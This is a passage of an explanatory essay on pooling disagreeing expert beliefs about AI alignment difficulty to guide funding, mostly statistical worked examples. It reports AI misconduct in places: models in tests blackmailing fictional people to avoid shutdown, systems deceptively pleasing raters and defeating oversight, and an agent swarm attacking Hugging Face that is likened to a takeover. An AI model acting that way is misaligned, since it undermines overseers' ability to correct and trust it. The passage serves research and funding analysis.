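# Combining disagreeing expert beliefs about how hard AI alignment is, in order to decide what to fund

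## What do experts disagree about, and what does a funder need to decide?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Developers of today's chatbots and software agents handle it largely by inspecting what the systems produce. They train a language model on a very large amount of text, then adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more common. When the model does something bad, someone can usually read the output, see the fault and train the model again.

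The method works as long as the people checking a system are at least as capable as the system. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from the company that makes the Claude models, uses chess as an example: a grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves, but a novice is unlikely to spot a grandmaster's. The leading AI companies intend to build systems that outperform human experts at nearly everything. If such a system pursued aims that conflicted with its developers' aims, its overseers might not notice until it had done serious damage.

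*Alignment difficulty* means how much work, and what kind, it will take to make advanced AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Some researchers think careful use of existing methods will be nearly enough. Others think no method proposed so far will work. A philanthropic funder has to choose between grants before this disagreement is resolved, and a grant that makes sense to one group can look useless, or even harmful, to the other.

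### Two scales of difficulty

Much of the debate uses a diagram that Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, posted in mid-2023. It marks five points on a scale of difficulty: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Inventors got steam engines working by trial and error, and the theory of heat came afterwards. Apollo, the American programme that put people on the Moon, took a vast budget, but the engineers knew roughly what they were buying. P versus NP is the open question in computer science of whether a computer can quickly solve every puzzle whose answer it can quickly check. Mathematicians lack the idea they need to settle it, and money can't reliably produce one. If alignment is impossible, the only work worth funding is work that keeps people from building the systems at all.

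Olah's landmarks are suggestive but imprecise. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, an essay from later the same year, replaces them with a scale of techniques. Each level is defined by the technique that would be just enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

| Level | What would be enough | What the world is like at that level |
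|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training | Even superhuman systems do the common-sense version of what people ask; misuse and recklessness remain |
| 2 | RLHF | Careful human ratings over many situations take care of the edge cases |
| 3 | Constitutional AI, in which a model gives feedback in place of some human raters | Human ratings alone are too sparse and unclear |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: AI tools that let people supervise work they could not judge unaided | Systems learn to please their raters deceptively, but better-than-human supervision of behaviour cures it |
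| 5 | Scalable oversight, with aligned AI systems also doing research on oversight | People need AI help to improve the supervision itself |
| 6 | Oversight that uses interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings | Deception survives even perfect feedback on behaviour |
| 7 | Experiments on potentially catastrophic systems | Models routinely defeat oversight, but developers can still contain and study them |
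| 8 | Theory, worked out in advance | Bad behaviour emerges too fast, or only after release, so experiments come too late |
| 9 | A new paradigm in place of deep learning | No modification of deep learning makes it safe |
| 10 | Nothing | Alignment is impossible in principle |

The problem changes sharply at levels 4 and 8 of the ladder. From level 4 upward, a system that earns perfect ratings has probably learned to model its raters and show them what they like, so good behaviour is no longer good evidence of good aims. From level 8 upward, the author assumes a "sharp left turn". This is a hypothesis from Nate Soares, one of the best-known pessimists, that a sufficiently capable system suddenly becomes far better at strategy and the methods that worked before no longer control it. The two scales do not convert exactly, but a fair reading puts levels 1 to 3 in Olah's trivial and steam-engine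 worlds, 4 to 7 around Apollo, and 8 and 9 near P versus NP.

The levels give an order but not the distances between them. The author suspects big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. In 2023 the author placed the methods in commercial use between levels 2 and 3 and thought that level was about right for the models of the time, but warned that the next generation might need level 5.

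### Where researchers stand

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is among the hopeful experts. In *Alignment is not solved*, which he wrote after the company released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, he says he is more optimistic than he has ever been, though he still considers the problem unsolved. His main evidence is an automated audit in which one AI agent tries to get the tested model to misbehave and a separate model judges the result. Scores improved a great deal over six months of 2025, and the rate at which models blackmailed fictional people to avoid being shut down fell to roughly zero in tests. Leike calls the measure very imperfect.

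His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the company, looked at much the same models that month and was less reassured. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he argues that it is still very possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo program, that little evidence so far rules this out, and that comparing it to P versus NP is probably too pessimistic. By September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above one in ten, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*.

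The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about advanced AI for many years, holds a more extreme view. It expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025, *The Problem*). Aaron Scher of MIRI repeated the warning in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (November 2026), which also features Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as a critic who thinks the fear of an AI takeover is overblown.

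The date of an expert's statement matters. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Months later, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the text of lectures he gave in November, Paul Christiano (2026), one of the inventors of RLHF, treats that attack as having followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if companies build as fast and as easily as they can.

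The experts' numbers reflect several separate disputes. One is over how much the good behaviour of present models counts as evidence. Leike and Hubinger agree that people can still read and understand what these models do, and that the hard part begins when they cannot. Hubinger also asks which dangers that evidence covers. At the start of 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance of catastrophe from training on text alone, 10–15% from training that accidentally brings out a malign persona, and 20–25% from training systems to pursue goals in the world over long periods, as an AI chief executive would have to. He has since cut the first figure to 1–5%. He still finds the last danger the most worrying, because when he wrote companies had barely begun that kind of training, so the good behaviour of existing models was weak evidence about it.

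Experts also disagree about how many chances the field will have to get alignment right. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. Transformer quotes him as saying that the field can fail many times and learn from its mistakes, since progress has been smooth. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI fears that there won't be time for many attempts.

Experts also disagree about what researchers need to achieve. Leike concedes that aligning a superintelligence might be extremely difficult, but he thinks researchers only need to build a system that they can trust and that does alignment research as well as they do, then let it do the rest. Hubinger likes the plan but points out that researchers must first align the automated researcher, which may already require solving some of the hard problems. Two people can therefore agree on every technical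 fact and still rate the difficulty differently, because they are rating different tasks.

Forecasts of catastrophe depend on how much effort goes into alignment as well as how hard it is. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, has written that the risk from misalignment could fall to 7% given political will and serious investment. Christiano's even odds assume the fastest and least careful path. Neither figure is a direct estimate of how hard alignment is, and a funder who compared them as if they were would be comparing guesses about politics as much as guesses about AI.

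### Why the answer changes the grants

According to Anthropic, if alignment is easy, catastrophic alignment failures are unlikely whatever any one organisation does, and the remaining dangers are misuse, mass automation and shifts of power between countries. A funder who knew alignment was easy would move money out of alignment and into policy and security.

If alignment is moderately hard, alignment research is worth funding. The useful projects are scalable oversight, interpretability and ways of using AI to speed up the research, along with governance work that gives the leading developers time to apply the results. If alignment is very hard, the same research may not succeed in time, and its most useful result is proof that its methods fail. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* recommends rigorous testing in that case, to show that the pessimists are right and build support for stopping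 AI development.

*Marginal value* is the good done by the next dollar spent on a given kind of work. It can differ greatly from the importance of the problem. Olah has defended Anthropic's emphasis on worlds where alignment is moderately hard on this ground. He argues that work on these worlds is the most efficient option at present because it might raise the chance that things go well from, say, 20% to 30%. A funder still has to multiply that gain by the probability that alignment is moderately hard. If that probability is 50%, the expected gain is about five percentage points, because the same money would achieve almost nothing if alignment turned out to be easy or hopeless.

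Funding a technique that is too weak to align a powerful system can also do damage, because the technique will often still make the system look aligned, and will make it more useful and profitable. Better RLHF is worth funding if alignment difficulty is at level 2, but at level 8 it may speed up development while hiding the misalignment. This is why, according to "Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty", pessimists tend to feel that "everyone more optimistic about alignment than me is just working on capabilities". The post argues that uncertainty weakens this complaint somewhat, since nobody can be sure that a given technique is too weak. But optimists can't be sure that the techniques they fund are strong enough, either.

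A funder who waits for the experts to agree may act too late, because the decisive evidence may come last. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios could look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Christiano sees a high risk of takeover within three years and some risk within six to twelve months, while research programmes take time to staff and longer to produce results. Hubinger adds that a developer in a race might not have time to do all the hard research at the end, even with AI doing most of it.

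Holding some money back also has value, as does paying for research that shows how hard alignment is. Early in 2025, Leike was nervous enough about the new models to write an internal memo, which by his own account did not age well. A funder who had moved the whole budget because of that worry would have regretted it. But holding everything back is a good choice only if alignment is easy or the decisive years are far away.

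### Two invented camps

To reason about such a choice with numbers, the funder needs expert opinions in a form that can be combined. A *credence distribution* is one person's probabilities spread over all the possible levels of difficulty. On a graph, it is a curve that is higher over the levels the person finds more likely, and the total area under it is one. A *peak* is a place where the curve is higher than on either side. A curve is *unimodal* if it has one peak and *bimodal* if it has two. A *camp* is a group of experts whose curves are close to one another and far from those of other groups. The *weight* of an expert or camp is its share of influence. Weights add up to one, so a funder who trusted one of two camps twice as much as the other would give them weights of two thirds and one third.

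The worked examples in the sections that follow all use the same two camps, which are inventions for the sake of illustration. On a scale of difficulty from 0 to 10, the optimists hold a bell curve (a normal distribution) with its centre at 3, and the pessimists hold one with its centre at 7. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and each camp has a weight of one half. With $x$ for the level of difficulty, the curves are

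$$f_{O}(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(x-3)^2/2}, \qquad f_{P}(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(x-7)^2/2}.$$

A standard deviation of 1 means that each camp puts about 68% of its probability within one level of its centre and about 95% within two. The optimists are thus nearly sure that the difficulty lies between 1 and 5, and the pessimists that it lies between 5 and 9. Each camp gives only 2.3% to the other's side of the midpoint. At level 7 the pessimists' curve stands about 3,000 times as high as the optimists'. (A sliver of each curve, a little over a tenth of one per cent, falls off the end of the scale, too little to matter.)

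On the ladder of techniques, the optimists expect something like constitutional AI to be enough, and the pessimists expect models that defeat oversight but remain containable. Real experts don't all fit these invented camps. MIRI would probably be more pessimistic, at level 8 or beyond, and Anthropic declined to take a strong stance, calling a wide range of scenarios plausible. Both camps are more certain than most of the people they represent, which simplifies the arithmetic but probably exaggerates the disagreement.

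The even spacing of the levels is also a convenience. If the step from 5 to 6 is really as long as three ordinary steps, redrawing the curve to the true distances would stretch and flatten it there, and its peak could move. The probability of lying above or below any given level would stay the same. Because peaks depend partly on how the levels are spaced, a funder should be slow to read much into them.

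Given two such curves, the funder can combine them with a pooling rule and fund the grants that look best under the combined curve. Or it can keep the curves separate and give each camp a share of the money to spend according to its own beliefs, similar to the worldview diversification that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) practises across its causes.

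## How can single-peaked views combine into two peaks, a plateau, or a peak nobody holds?

The optimists' curve peaks at level 3 and the pessimists' curve peaks at level 7. The shape of the merged curve depends on the rule the funder uses. The two most studied rules, according to Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), are linear pooling and geometric (or logarithmic) pooling. Linear pooling averages the experts' probabilities, which here gives a curve with two peaks. Geometric pooling multiplies them, which gives one peak at level 5, a level both camps think unlikely.

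Both results are arithmetically correct. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, by Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, reviews decades of work on the problem and concludes that no pooling rule is universally accepted or best in every case, and that different rules can give very different answers.

### The two formulas

For experts (or camps) numbered 1 to $n$, let $f_i(x)$ be the height of expert $i$'s curve at difficulty level $x$, and let $w_i$ be that expert's weight. The height of a curve at a point is called its *density*. The probability that the difficulty lies between two levels is the area under the curve between them, so a density is not itself a probability.

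Linear pooling takes the weighted average of the heights:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,f_i(x).$$

The sign $\sum$ means adding up the terms for all the experts. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) describes this weighted average as the standard approach for a decision maker who doesn't want to add their own judgement. Using this average amounts to picking one expert at random, with chances equal to the weights, and adopting that expert's beliefs.

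Geometric pooling raises each height to the power of the expert's weight, multiplies the results and rescales them. In the notation used here, the formula that de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2021), in *Combining probability distributions*, give is

$$f_{\text{geo}}(x)=\frac{\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)^{w_i}}{\int \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i(t)^{w_i}\,dt}.$$

The sign $\prod$ means "multiply the terms for all the experts". With two equally weighted camps, the numerator is the square root of the product of their two heights. The integral in the denominator is the area under the numerator's curve, with $t$ running over every possible level, and dividing by it makes the area under the pooled curve one. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the multiplication into a weighted average of the experts' logarithms, minus a constant, which is why the method is called "logarithmic pooling".

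Here are both rules applied to the two camps.

| Level | Optimists | Pessimists | Linear pool | Square root of the product | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.399 | 0.0001 | 0.200 | 0.007 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 0.242 | 0.004 | 0.123 | 0.033 | 0.242 |
| 5 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.399 |
| 6 | 0.004 | 0.242 | 0.123 | 0.033 | 0.242 |
| 7 | 0.0001 | 0.399 | 0.200 | 0.007 | 0.054 |

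### When linear pooling gives two peaks

The linear pool adds the two camps' curves at half height. Its density is about 0.20 at its peaks, levels 3 and 7, and 0.054 at level 5, which is 73% lower. The average level is also 5, so a funder who looked only at the average would plan for the least likely level between the two peaks.

The pool is also wider than either camp's curve. Its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is the average of the camps' variances, 1, plus the variance of their centres, 4, which gives 5, or a standard deviation of about 2.2. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) showed in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that if each expert's spread is about right, the linear pool is too wide.

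The linear pool of two equally weighted bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ has two peaks if and only if their centres are more than $2\sigma$ apart. Statisticians usually credit this rule to a problem that Cohen published in the *American Mathematical Monthly* in 1956. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) traces it back at least to de Helguero in 1904, and *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* (Ray and Lindsay, 2005) also credits him. Although it looks obvious that two bell curves can never average to more than two peaks, de Helguero and the *Monthly* both gave proofs.

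If one takes that for granted, as Schilling and colleagues do, the rest of the proof is short. A bell curve bends downwards, like a dome, within one standard deviation of its centre, and upwards, like a bowl, everywhere else. The pooled curve is level midway between the two centres, because one camp's curve falls there exactly as fast as the other's rises. If the centres are more than $2\sigma$ apart, the midpoint is more than one standard deviation from each, so both curves bend upwards there. Their average does too, so the midpoint is the bottom of a valley with a peak on each side. If the centres are less than $2\sigma$ apart, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint, so it is a peak.

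Sitek (2016), in *The Modes of a Mixture of Two Normal Distributions*, reaches the same result by calculating the second derivative of the pooled curve, which measures how it bends. With $d$ for the distance between the centres and $m$ for the midpoint, it works out as

$$f_{\text{lin}}''(m)=\frac{1}{\sigma^{2}}\left(\frac{d^{2}}{4\sigma^{2}}-1\right)\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-d^{2}/8\sigma^{2}}.$$

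Only the bracket can be negative, and it changes sign at $d=2\sigma$. For the two camps, $d=4$ and $\sigma=1$, so the bracket equals 3 and the midpoint is a local minimum.

By the same rule, the two peaks also depend on how confident the camps are. If the centres stay at 3 and 7 but each camp has a standard deviation of 2, the centres are exactly $2\sigma$ apart. The pool becomes one broad hump, with a density of about 0.121 at level 5 and 0.113 at levels 3 and 7, even though each camp still considers the same level most likely. (About 7% of each curve falls off the end of the scale.) Real experts are mostly less certain than the invented camps, so a funder could merge two groups who disagree by four levels and see no sign of two camps in the result.

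The rule needs adjusting when the weights or the spreads differ. Eisenberger, Behboodian, and Robertson and Fryer worked out more general conditions between 1964 and 1970. Behboodian showed that if the centres are no further apart than twice the smaller standard deviation, there is one peak whatever the weights. Schilling and colleagues calculated that, with equal spreads, the centres have to be about 2.4 standard deviations apart before a second peak appears if the weights are split 40–60, and about 2.7 if they are split 30–70.

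The invented camps are 4 apart, so the second peak is hard to remove. As the funder gives the pessimists less weight, their peak survives until that weight falls to about 1.3%. *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures* (2017) describes the same general pattern, in which widely separated curves give two peaks unless one weight is close to zero. But a peak can exist and hardly matter. At a weight of 5%, the pessimists' peak is one nineteenth as high as the optimists', and the funder can judge how seriously to take it from the area under it.

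### Flat tops and plateaus

Suppose the camps disagree less, with centres at 4 and 6 and a standard deviation of 1 each, which is the borderline case again. The pooled density is 0.242 at level 5, 0.241 at 4.5 and 5.5, and 0.226 at 4 and 6. The curve still has a peak at 5, but it falls very slowly on both sides. Cook (2022), in *How flat is a normal mixture on top?*, points out that adult heights, with men and women taken together, have much the same shape. Neither camp thinks level 5 is the likeliest, so linear pooling can also put the highest point where no expert puts it. At any given level, though, the pooled density cannot exceed the highest of the experts' own densities. At level 5, both camps and the pool have a density of 0.242.

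A third camp can fill in the valley between two peaks. If moderates join the original pair, with a bell curve centred on 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and each camp gets a weight of one third, the pooled density is 0.151 at level 3, 0.163 at level 4 and 0.169 at level 5, and the curve is symmetric around level 5. A funder reading this near-plateau would conclude that everything from 3 to 7 is about equally likely. None of the three camps believes that; each is 95% sure that the answer lies within about two levels of its own centre.

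A truly flat plateau needs curves of a different shape. Schilling and colleagues use triangular curves to show that two peaks can merge. If one camp's curve rises and falls in straight lines from level 1 to 7 with its peak at 4, and the other camp's does the same from 3 to 9 with its peak at 6, their average is a constant 0.222 between 4 and 6, because one curve falls as steeply as the other rises.

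Height also suggests that people easily see peaks that aren't there. Textbooks have long used it as the standard example of a two-peaked distribution, partly because of a 1975 photograph in which Brian Joiner lined up his Penn State students by height. Schilling and colleagues checked American survey data and found that the combined curve has one peak. Men in their twenties averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, a difference of 5.2 inches, while the two standard deviations added up to nearly 5.7.

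Schilling and colleagues suggest that Joiner's students formed two peaks anyway because the sample was small and students round their heights to popular numbers such as six feet. A similar photograph from 1914 also shows two peaks, though all 175 students in it were men. Experts also like round numbers, and there are seldom many of them, so two humps in a bar chart of a few dozen answers are weak evidence of two camps. The dip between the humps would have to be deep to be strong evidence. Schilling and colleagues calculate that a dip as deep as the one in Joiner's photograph, 36%, needs centres about three standard deviations apart.

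On a single scale, linear pooling of bell curves can't produce more peaks than there are experts. Améndola and Rodriguez (2026), in *A ridgeline correspondence criterion*, cite this limit and show that when two curves have different centres, every peak lies strictly between them. The two camps' peaks are therefore actually at 3.001 and 6.999. The limit can fail when experts answer two questions together. *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures* includes an example in which two two-dimensional bell curves average to three peaks.

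Suppose one expert is sure how hard alignment is but has little idea how many years remain to solve it, while another is sure about the years but vague about the difficulty. Plotted with difficulty on one axis and years on the other, their beliefs form two long, narrow ridges that cross. The heights add where the ridges cross, which can create a third peak at a combination of difficulty and years that neither expert thinks most likely.

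### How geometric pooling makes one peak in the middle

For two equally weighted bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the square root of the product depends on the sum of two squares. A little algebra rewrites that sum:

$$(x-3)^2+(x-7)^2=2(x-5)^2+8.$$

The first term on the right describes a bell curve centred on 5, and the 8 is a constant. Putting this into the camps' formulas gives

$$\sqrt{f_O(x)\,f_P(x)}=e^{-2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(x-5)^2/2}.$$

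The area under this curve is $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135. Multiplying the curve by about 7.4 brings the area to 1 and gives a bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 1. Its density at 5 is 0.399, while each camp's own density there is 0.054.

A funder who uses the geometric pool accepts a strong claim that neither camp makes. Each camp gives a 16% chance that the difficulty lies between 4 and 6, but the geometric pool gives 68%. The chance of level 8 or above, where only theory or an entirely new paradigm would be enough, is 7.9% under the linear pool and about 0.13% under the geometric one.

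Geometric pooling puts the peak in the middle because it averages ratios. To compare levels 5 and 7, it takes the geometric mean of how many times likelier each camp thinks 5 is than 7. The optimists think 5 is about 400 times likelier than 7, while the pessimists think 7 is about 7.4 times likelier than 5. The optimists' ratio is much more extreme, so the pool makes 5 about 7.4 times likelier than 7. By symmetry, it also makes 5 about 7.4 times likelier than 3. The pool peaks at 5 because each camp considers the other's favourite level very unlikely.

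The rescaling hides how far apart the camps were. If their centres were 1 and 9, the area under the square root of the product would be only about 0.0003. After rescaling, the pool would be a bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the same as for camps centred on 4 and 6. A funder who saw only the geometric pool could not tell mild disagreement from a complete split. The linear pool, by contrast, gets wider as the camps move apart.

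De Carvalho and colleagues prove a general version of the single-peak result. A curve is *log-concave* if its logarithm bends downwards everywhere, and such a curve never has two separate peaks. Bell curves are log-concave because their logarithms are upside-down parabolas. The paper shows that geometric pooling of log-concave curves always gives another log-concave curve, whatever the weights, and that no other pooling rule always does. So the geometric pool of bell-shaped beliefs never has two peaks, however much the experts disagree.

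### Confident experts gain influence

The camps so far have been equally sure of themselves. For bell curves with different spreads, it helps to work with *precision*, which is one divided by the variance. Write $\mu_i$ for the centre of expert $i$'s curve, $\sigma_i$ for its standard deviation and $\tau_i=1/\sigma_i^2$ for its precision. The logarithm of the curve is $-\tau_i(x-\mu_i)^2/2$ plus a constant. Take the weighted average of these logarithms and multiply out the squares:

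$$-\frac{1}{2}\Big[x^2\sum_i w_i\tau_i-2x\sum_i w_i\tau_i\mu_i\Big]+\text{constant}.$$

This is the logarithm of another bell curve. Completing the square gives its precision and its centre:

$$\tau_{\text{geo}}=\sum_i w_i\tau_i,\qquad \mu_{\text{geo}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\tau_i\mu_i}{\sum_i w_i\tau_i}.$$

The pooled precision is the weighted average of the experts' precisions. The pooled centre is a weighted average of their centres, with each expert's weight multiplied by their precision.

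If the pessimists become twice as sure, with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, their precision rises from 1 to 4. The pooled precision is then 2.5, and the pooled centre is $(0.5\times1\times3+0.5\times4\times7)/2.5=6.2$. The funder's weights are the same, but the centre has moved by more than a level because the pessimists are surer of the view they already held.

| Pessimists' standard deviation | Centre of the geometric pool | Its standard deviation | Mean of the linear pool |
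|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 1.26 | 5 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 0.63 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 6.8 | 0.34 | 5 |

Confidence also affects linear pooling, but it changes only the shape of the combined distribution. If the pessimists' standard deviation is 0.5, their peak is twice as high as the optimists'. The area under each peak is still one half, so the mean stays at 5.

The same thing happens with a yes-or-no question. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) considers one expert who gives an outcome a probability of 0.1% and another who gives it 50%. The geometric pool is about 3%, while the linear pool is about 25%. The expert who said 0.1% might know something or might be overconfident, and the formula gives the same result either way.

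De Carvalho and colleagues also pooled real data from six studies of how common HIV was among men who have sex with men in Brazil. The studies' estimates ranged from about 7% to 24%. Geometric pooling with equal weights gave 12.2% when each study's uncertainty was described with a bell curve, and 15.0% when it was described with a beta curve, which stays between 0 and 1. The results differ mostly because, for a study of a given size, the bell curve is narrower when the estimate is low, which gave the low estimates more influence. The bell-curve pool had a range of 9.9% to 14.5%, which leaves out the 24% that two of the six studies found. A funder who turns interviews with experts into curves also has to choose a family of curves, and under geometric pooling that choice can move the answer by a few percentage points.

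### A zero is a veto

The geometric pool raises each expert's density to the power of that expert's weight and multiplies the results. If one expert with any positive weight gives a difficulty level a density of exactly zero, the pool gives it zero too, however likely the other experts think it is.

Suppose the optimists decide that difficulty above level 6 is impossible and cut off their curve there. Their own curve barely changes, since only 0.13% of their probability was above 6. But about 16% of the geometric pool was above 6, and all of it disappears. The pooled curve still peaks at 5 but drops to zero at 6. The cutoff would have the same effect even if the optimists' weight were one in a thousand. Under linear pooling, the chance of a level above 6 would stay at about 42%, because the pessimists still assign probability to those levels.

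When two experts each rule out a different difficulty level, geometric pooling can produce a belief that neither comes close to holding, because it gives zero to any level that either expert rules out. For example, an optimist might give easy and moderate 50% each and hard zero, while a pessimist gives moderate and hard 50% each and easy zero. Geometric pooling then gives moderate 100%, while linear pooling gives it 50%, as both experts did.

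Replacing the zeros with small numbers helps, but the result depends heavily on how small they are. If each expert gives the least likely outcome 1% and splits the rest evenly, the geometric pool puts 78% on moderate. At 0.1%, it puts 92% there, 14 points more. Few people can say whether they think an outcome has a 1% or a 0.1% chance, especially when the problem is one nobody has faced before.

The product of the experts' curves can't be rescaled if the curves don't overlap anywhere. If an optimist rules out everything above level 5 and a pessimist rules out everything below level 8, the product is zero at every level, and rescaling it means dividing zero by zero.

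### Heavy tails bring the two peaks back

The geometric pool of the two camps has one peak because bell curves fall away so quickly. A *Cauchy* curve looks like a bell curve near its centre but has much heavier tails, so extreme values stay plausible. With its centre at $c$ and a scale of 1, its density is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\pi\,[1+(x-c)^2]}.$$

The scale of a Cauchy curve is the distance from its centre at which it has fallen to half its height. An optimist with a bell curve thinks level 3 is about 3,000 times likelier than level 7, while an optimist with a Cauchy curve thinks it is 17 times likelier. The Cauchy curve is probably closer to how a thoughtful person feels about being wrong.

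Give the camps Cauchy curves centred on 3 and 7. (About 15% of each falls off the scale, but cutting off the ends leaves the peaks where they are.) With equal weights, the geometric pool is highest where the product $[1+(x-3)^2][1+(x-7)^2]$ is smallest. To see where that is, write $u$ for the distance from the midpoint and $h$ for half the distance between the centres. The product becomes

$$u^4+2(1-h^2)\,u^2+(1+h^2)^2.$$

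When $h$ is 1 or less, this is smallest at $u=0$ and the pool has a single peak at the midpoint. When $h$ is greater than 1, it is smallest at $u=\pm\sqrt{h^2-1}$, so the geometric pool has two peaks when the centres are more than two scale units apart. The rule for linear pooling of bell curves looks the same, and the reason is similar. The logarithm of a Cauchy curve bends downwards only within one scale unit of the centre, so the curve is not log-concave and the theorem of de Carvalho and colleagues does not apply.

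With the centres at 3 and 7, $h$ is 2 and geometric pooling puts the peaks at about 3.3 and 6.7. The density at level 5 is 20% below the peaks. With linear pooling of the same curves, it is about 62% below. Geometric pooling still moves the camps' peaks towards each other, but it merges them only if the camps are already close.

### Beliefs about the chance of success

Some experts prefer to estimate the chance that a research programme will succeed rather than use difficulty levels. Because they are unsure of that chance, they spread their belief over all values from 0 to 1. Statisticians often describe such beliefs with a *beta* distribution. Beta($a$, $b$) has a density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$, where $p$ is the chance of success, and its mean is $a/(a+b)$.

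Let the pessimists hold Beta(0.5, 1.5) and the optimists Beta(1.5, 0.5):

$$g_P(p)=\frac{2}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad g_O(p)=\frac{2}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

The pessimists' mean is 25%, and their curve is highest near zero and falls all the way to 1. The optimists' curve is its mirror image, with a mean of 75%. Linear pooling with equal weights gives

$$\frac{g_P(p)+g_O(p)}{2}=\frac{1}{\pi}\cdot\frac{(1-p)+p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

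This is Beta(0.5, 0.5), a U-shaped curve. Under it, the programme's chance of success $p$ is more likely to be close to 0 or 1 than to one half. There is a 41% chance that $p$ is below 0.1 or above 0.9.

In the geometric pool, the two square roots are reciprocals, so their product is 1 at every value of $p$. After rescaling, the pool is a flat line, Beta(1, 1). De Carvalho and colleagues give the general rule that geometric pooling of beta curves produces another beta curve, whose $a$ and $b$ are the weighted averages of the experts' values. Here both averages are 1.

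So two experts with definite and opposite opinions can pool to a flat curve, on which every value of $p$ is equally likely. This curve gives a 20% chance that $p$ is below 0.1 or above 0.9, half the chance under the U-shaped curve. Both pools have a mean of 50%, so the difference wouldn't matter to a funder who only wanted to know the average chance of success. It would matter to a funder who could learn more before spending the rest of the money, because an early result is more likely to settle the question under the U-shaped curve.

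### Averaging the answers instead of the probabilities

Some people who combine forecasts ask each expert for *quantiles* and average those. A quantile is the level that the difficulty stays below with a given probability. The 50% quantile is the median, for instance, and the 95% quantile is a level the expert is 95% sure the difficulty won't exceed. If $F_i^{-1}(q)$ is expert $i$'s quantile for probability $q$, the pooled quantile is

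$$Q(q)=\sum_i w_i\,F_i^{-1}(q).$$

Linear pooling averages the cumulative probability curves vertically, at each difficulty level, while quantile averaging averages them horizontally, at each probability. For bell curves, quantile averaging averages the centres and the standard deviations, so the two camps combine into a bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the same curve that geometric pooling gave. The optimists' 95% quantile is 4.6 and the pessimists' is 8.6, so the combined 95% quantile is 6.6, compared with 8.3 under the linear pool.

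Quantile averaging matches geometric pooling only when the camps are equally confident. If the pessimists' standard deviation is 0.5, the geometric pool moves to 6.2, while the quantile average stays centred on 5, with a standard deviation of 0.75, because confident experts don't pull its centre towards themselves. With the two Cauchy curves, quantile averaging gives one Cauchy curve centred on 5, where geometric pooling gave two peaks. One camp also can't veto a level by giving it zero probability. If the optimists cut off their curve at 6, the pessimists' upper quantiles still pull the average above 6. But quantile averaging can rule out levels that an expert considered possible. If the optimists spread their belief evenly from 1 to 5 and the pessimists from 5 to 9, the pooled curve runs from 3 to 7 and gives levels 1 to 3 no chance.

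Quantile averaging also depends on how far apart the levels are. If the step from level 5 to level 6 is as long as three ordinary steps, level 3 stays at position 3 but level 7 moves to position 9. The average of the two medians is then position 6, a third of the way from level 5 to level 6, instead of exactly level 5. Linear and geometric pooling leave the median at level 5 in both cases, because stretching the scale multiplies every expert's density by the same factor at each level, and either formula then multiplies the pooled density by that factor too.

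Stretching the scale changes the peaks under all three rules. The geometric pool's density now drops from 0.40 to 0.13 just above level 5, because the same probability is spread over three times the distance. It then rises to 0.24 just above level 6. The single peak that geometric pooling made from two camps has split back into two, although no expert's probabilities have changed.

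## Which pooling rule suits experts who disagree about alignment?

Linear pooling gives a 7.9% chance that alignment difficulty is at level 8 or above, and geometric pooling gives 0.13%. A funder deciding whether to pay for a new paradigm needs a reason to believe one number over the other. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the philosophical literature, say that the right rule depends on what the pooled opinion is for. Philosophers have mostly compared the rules by the properties each one guarantees, and forecasters by how well each one has scored. Neither comparison settles which rule to use for alignment unless the funder also asks why the experts disagree.

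### What each rule guarantees

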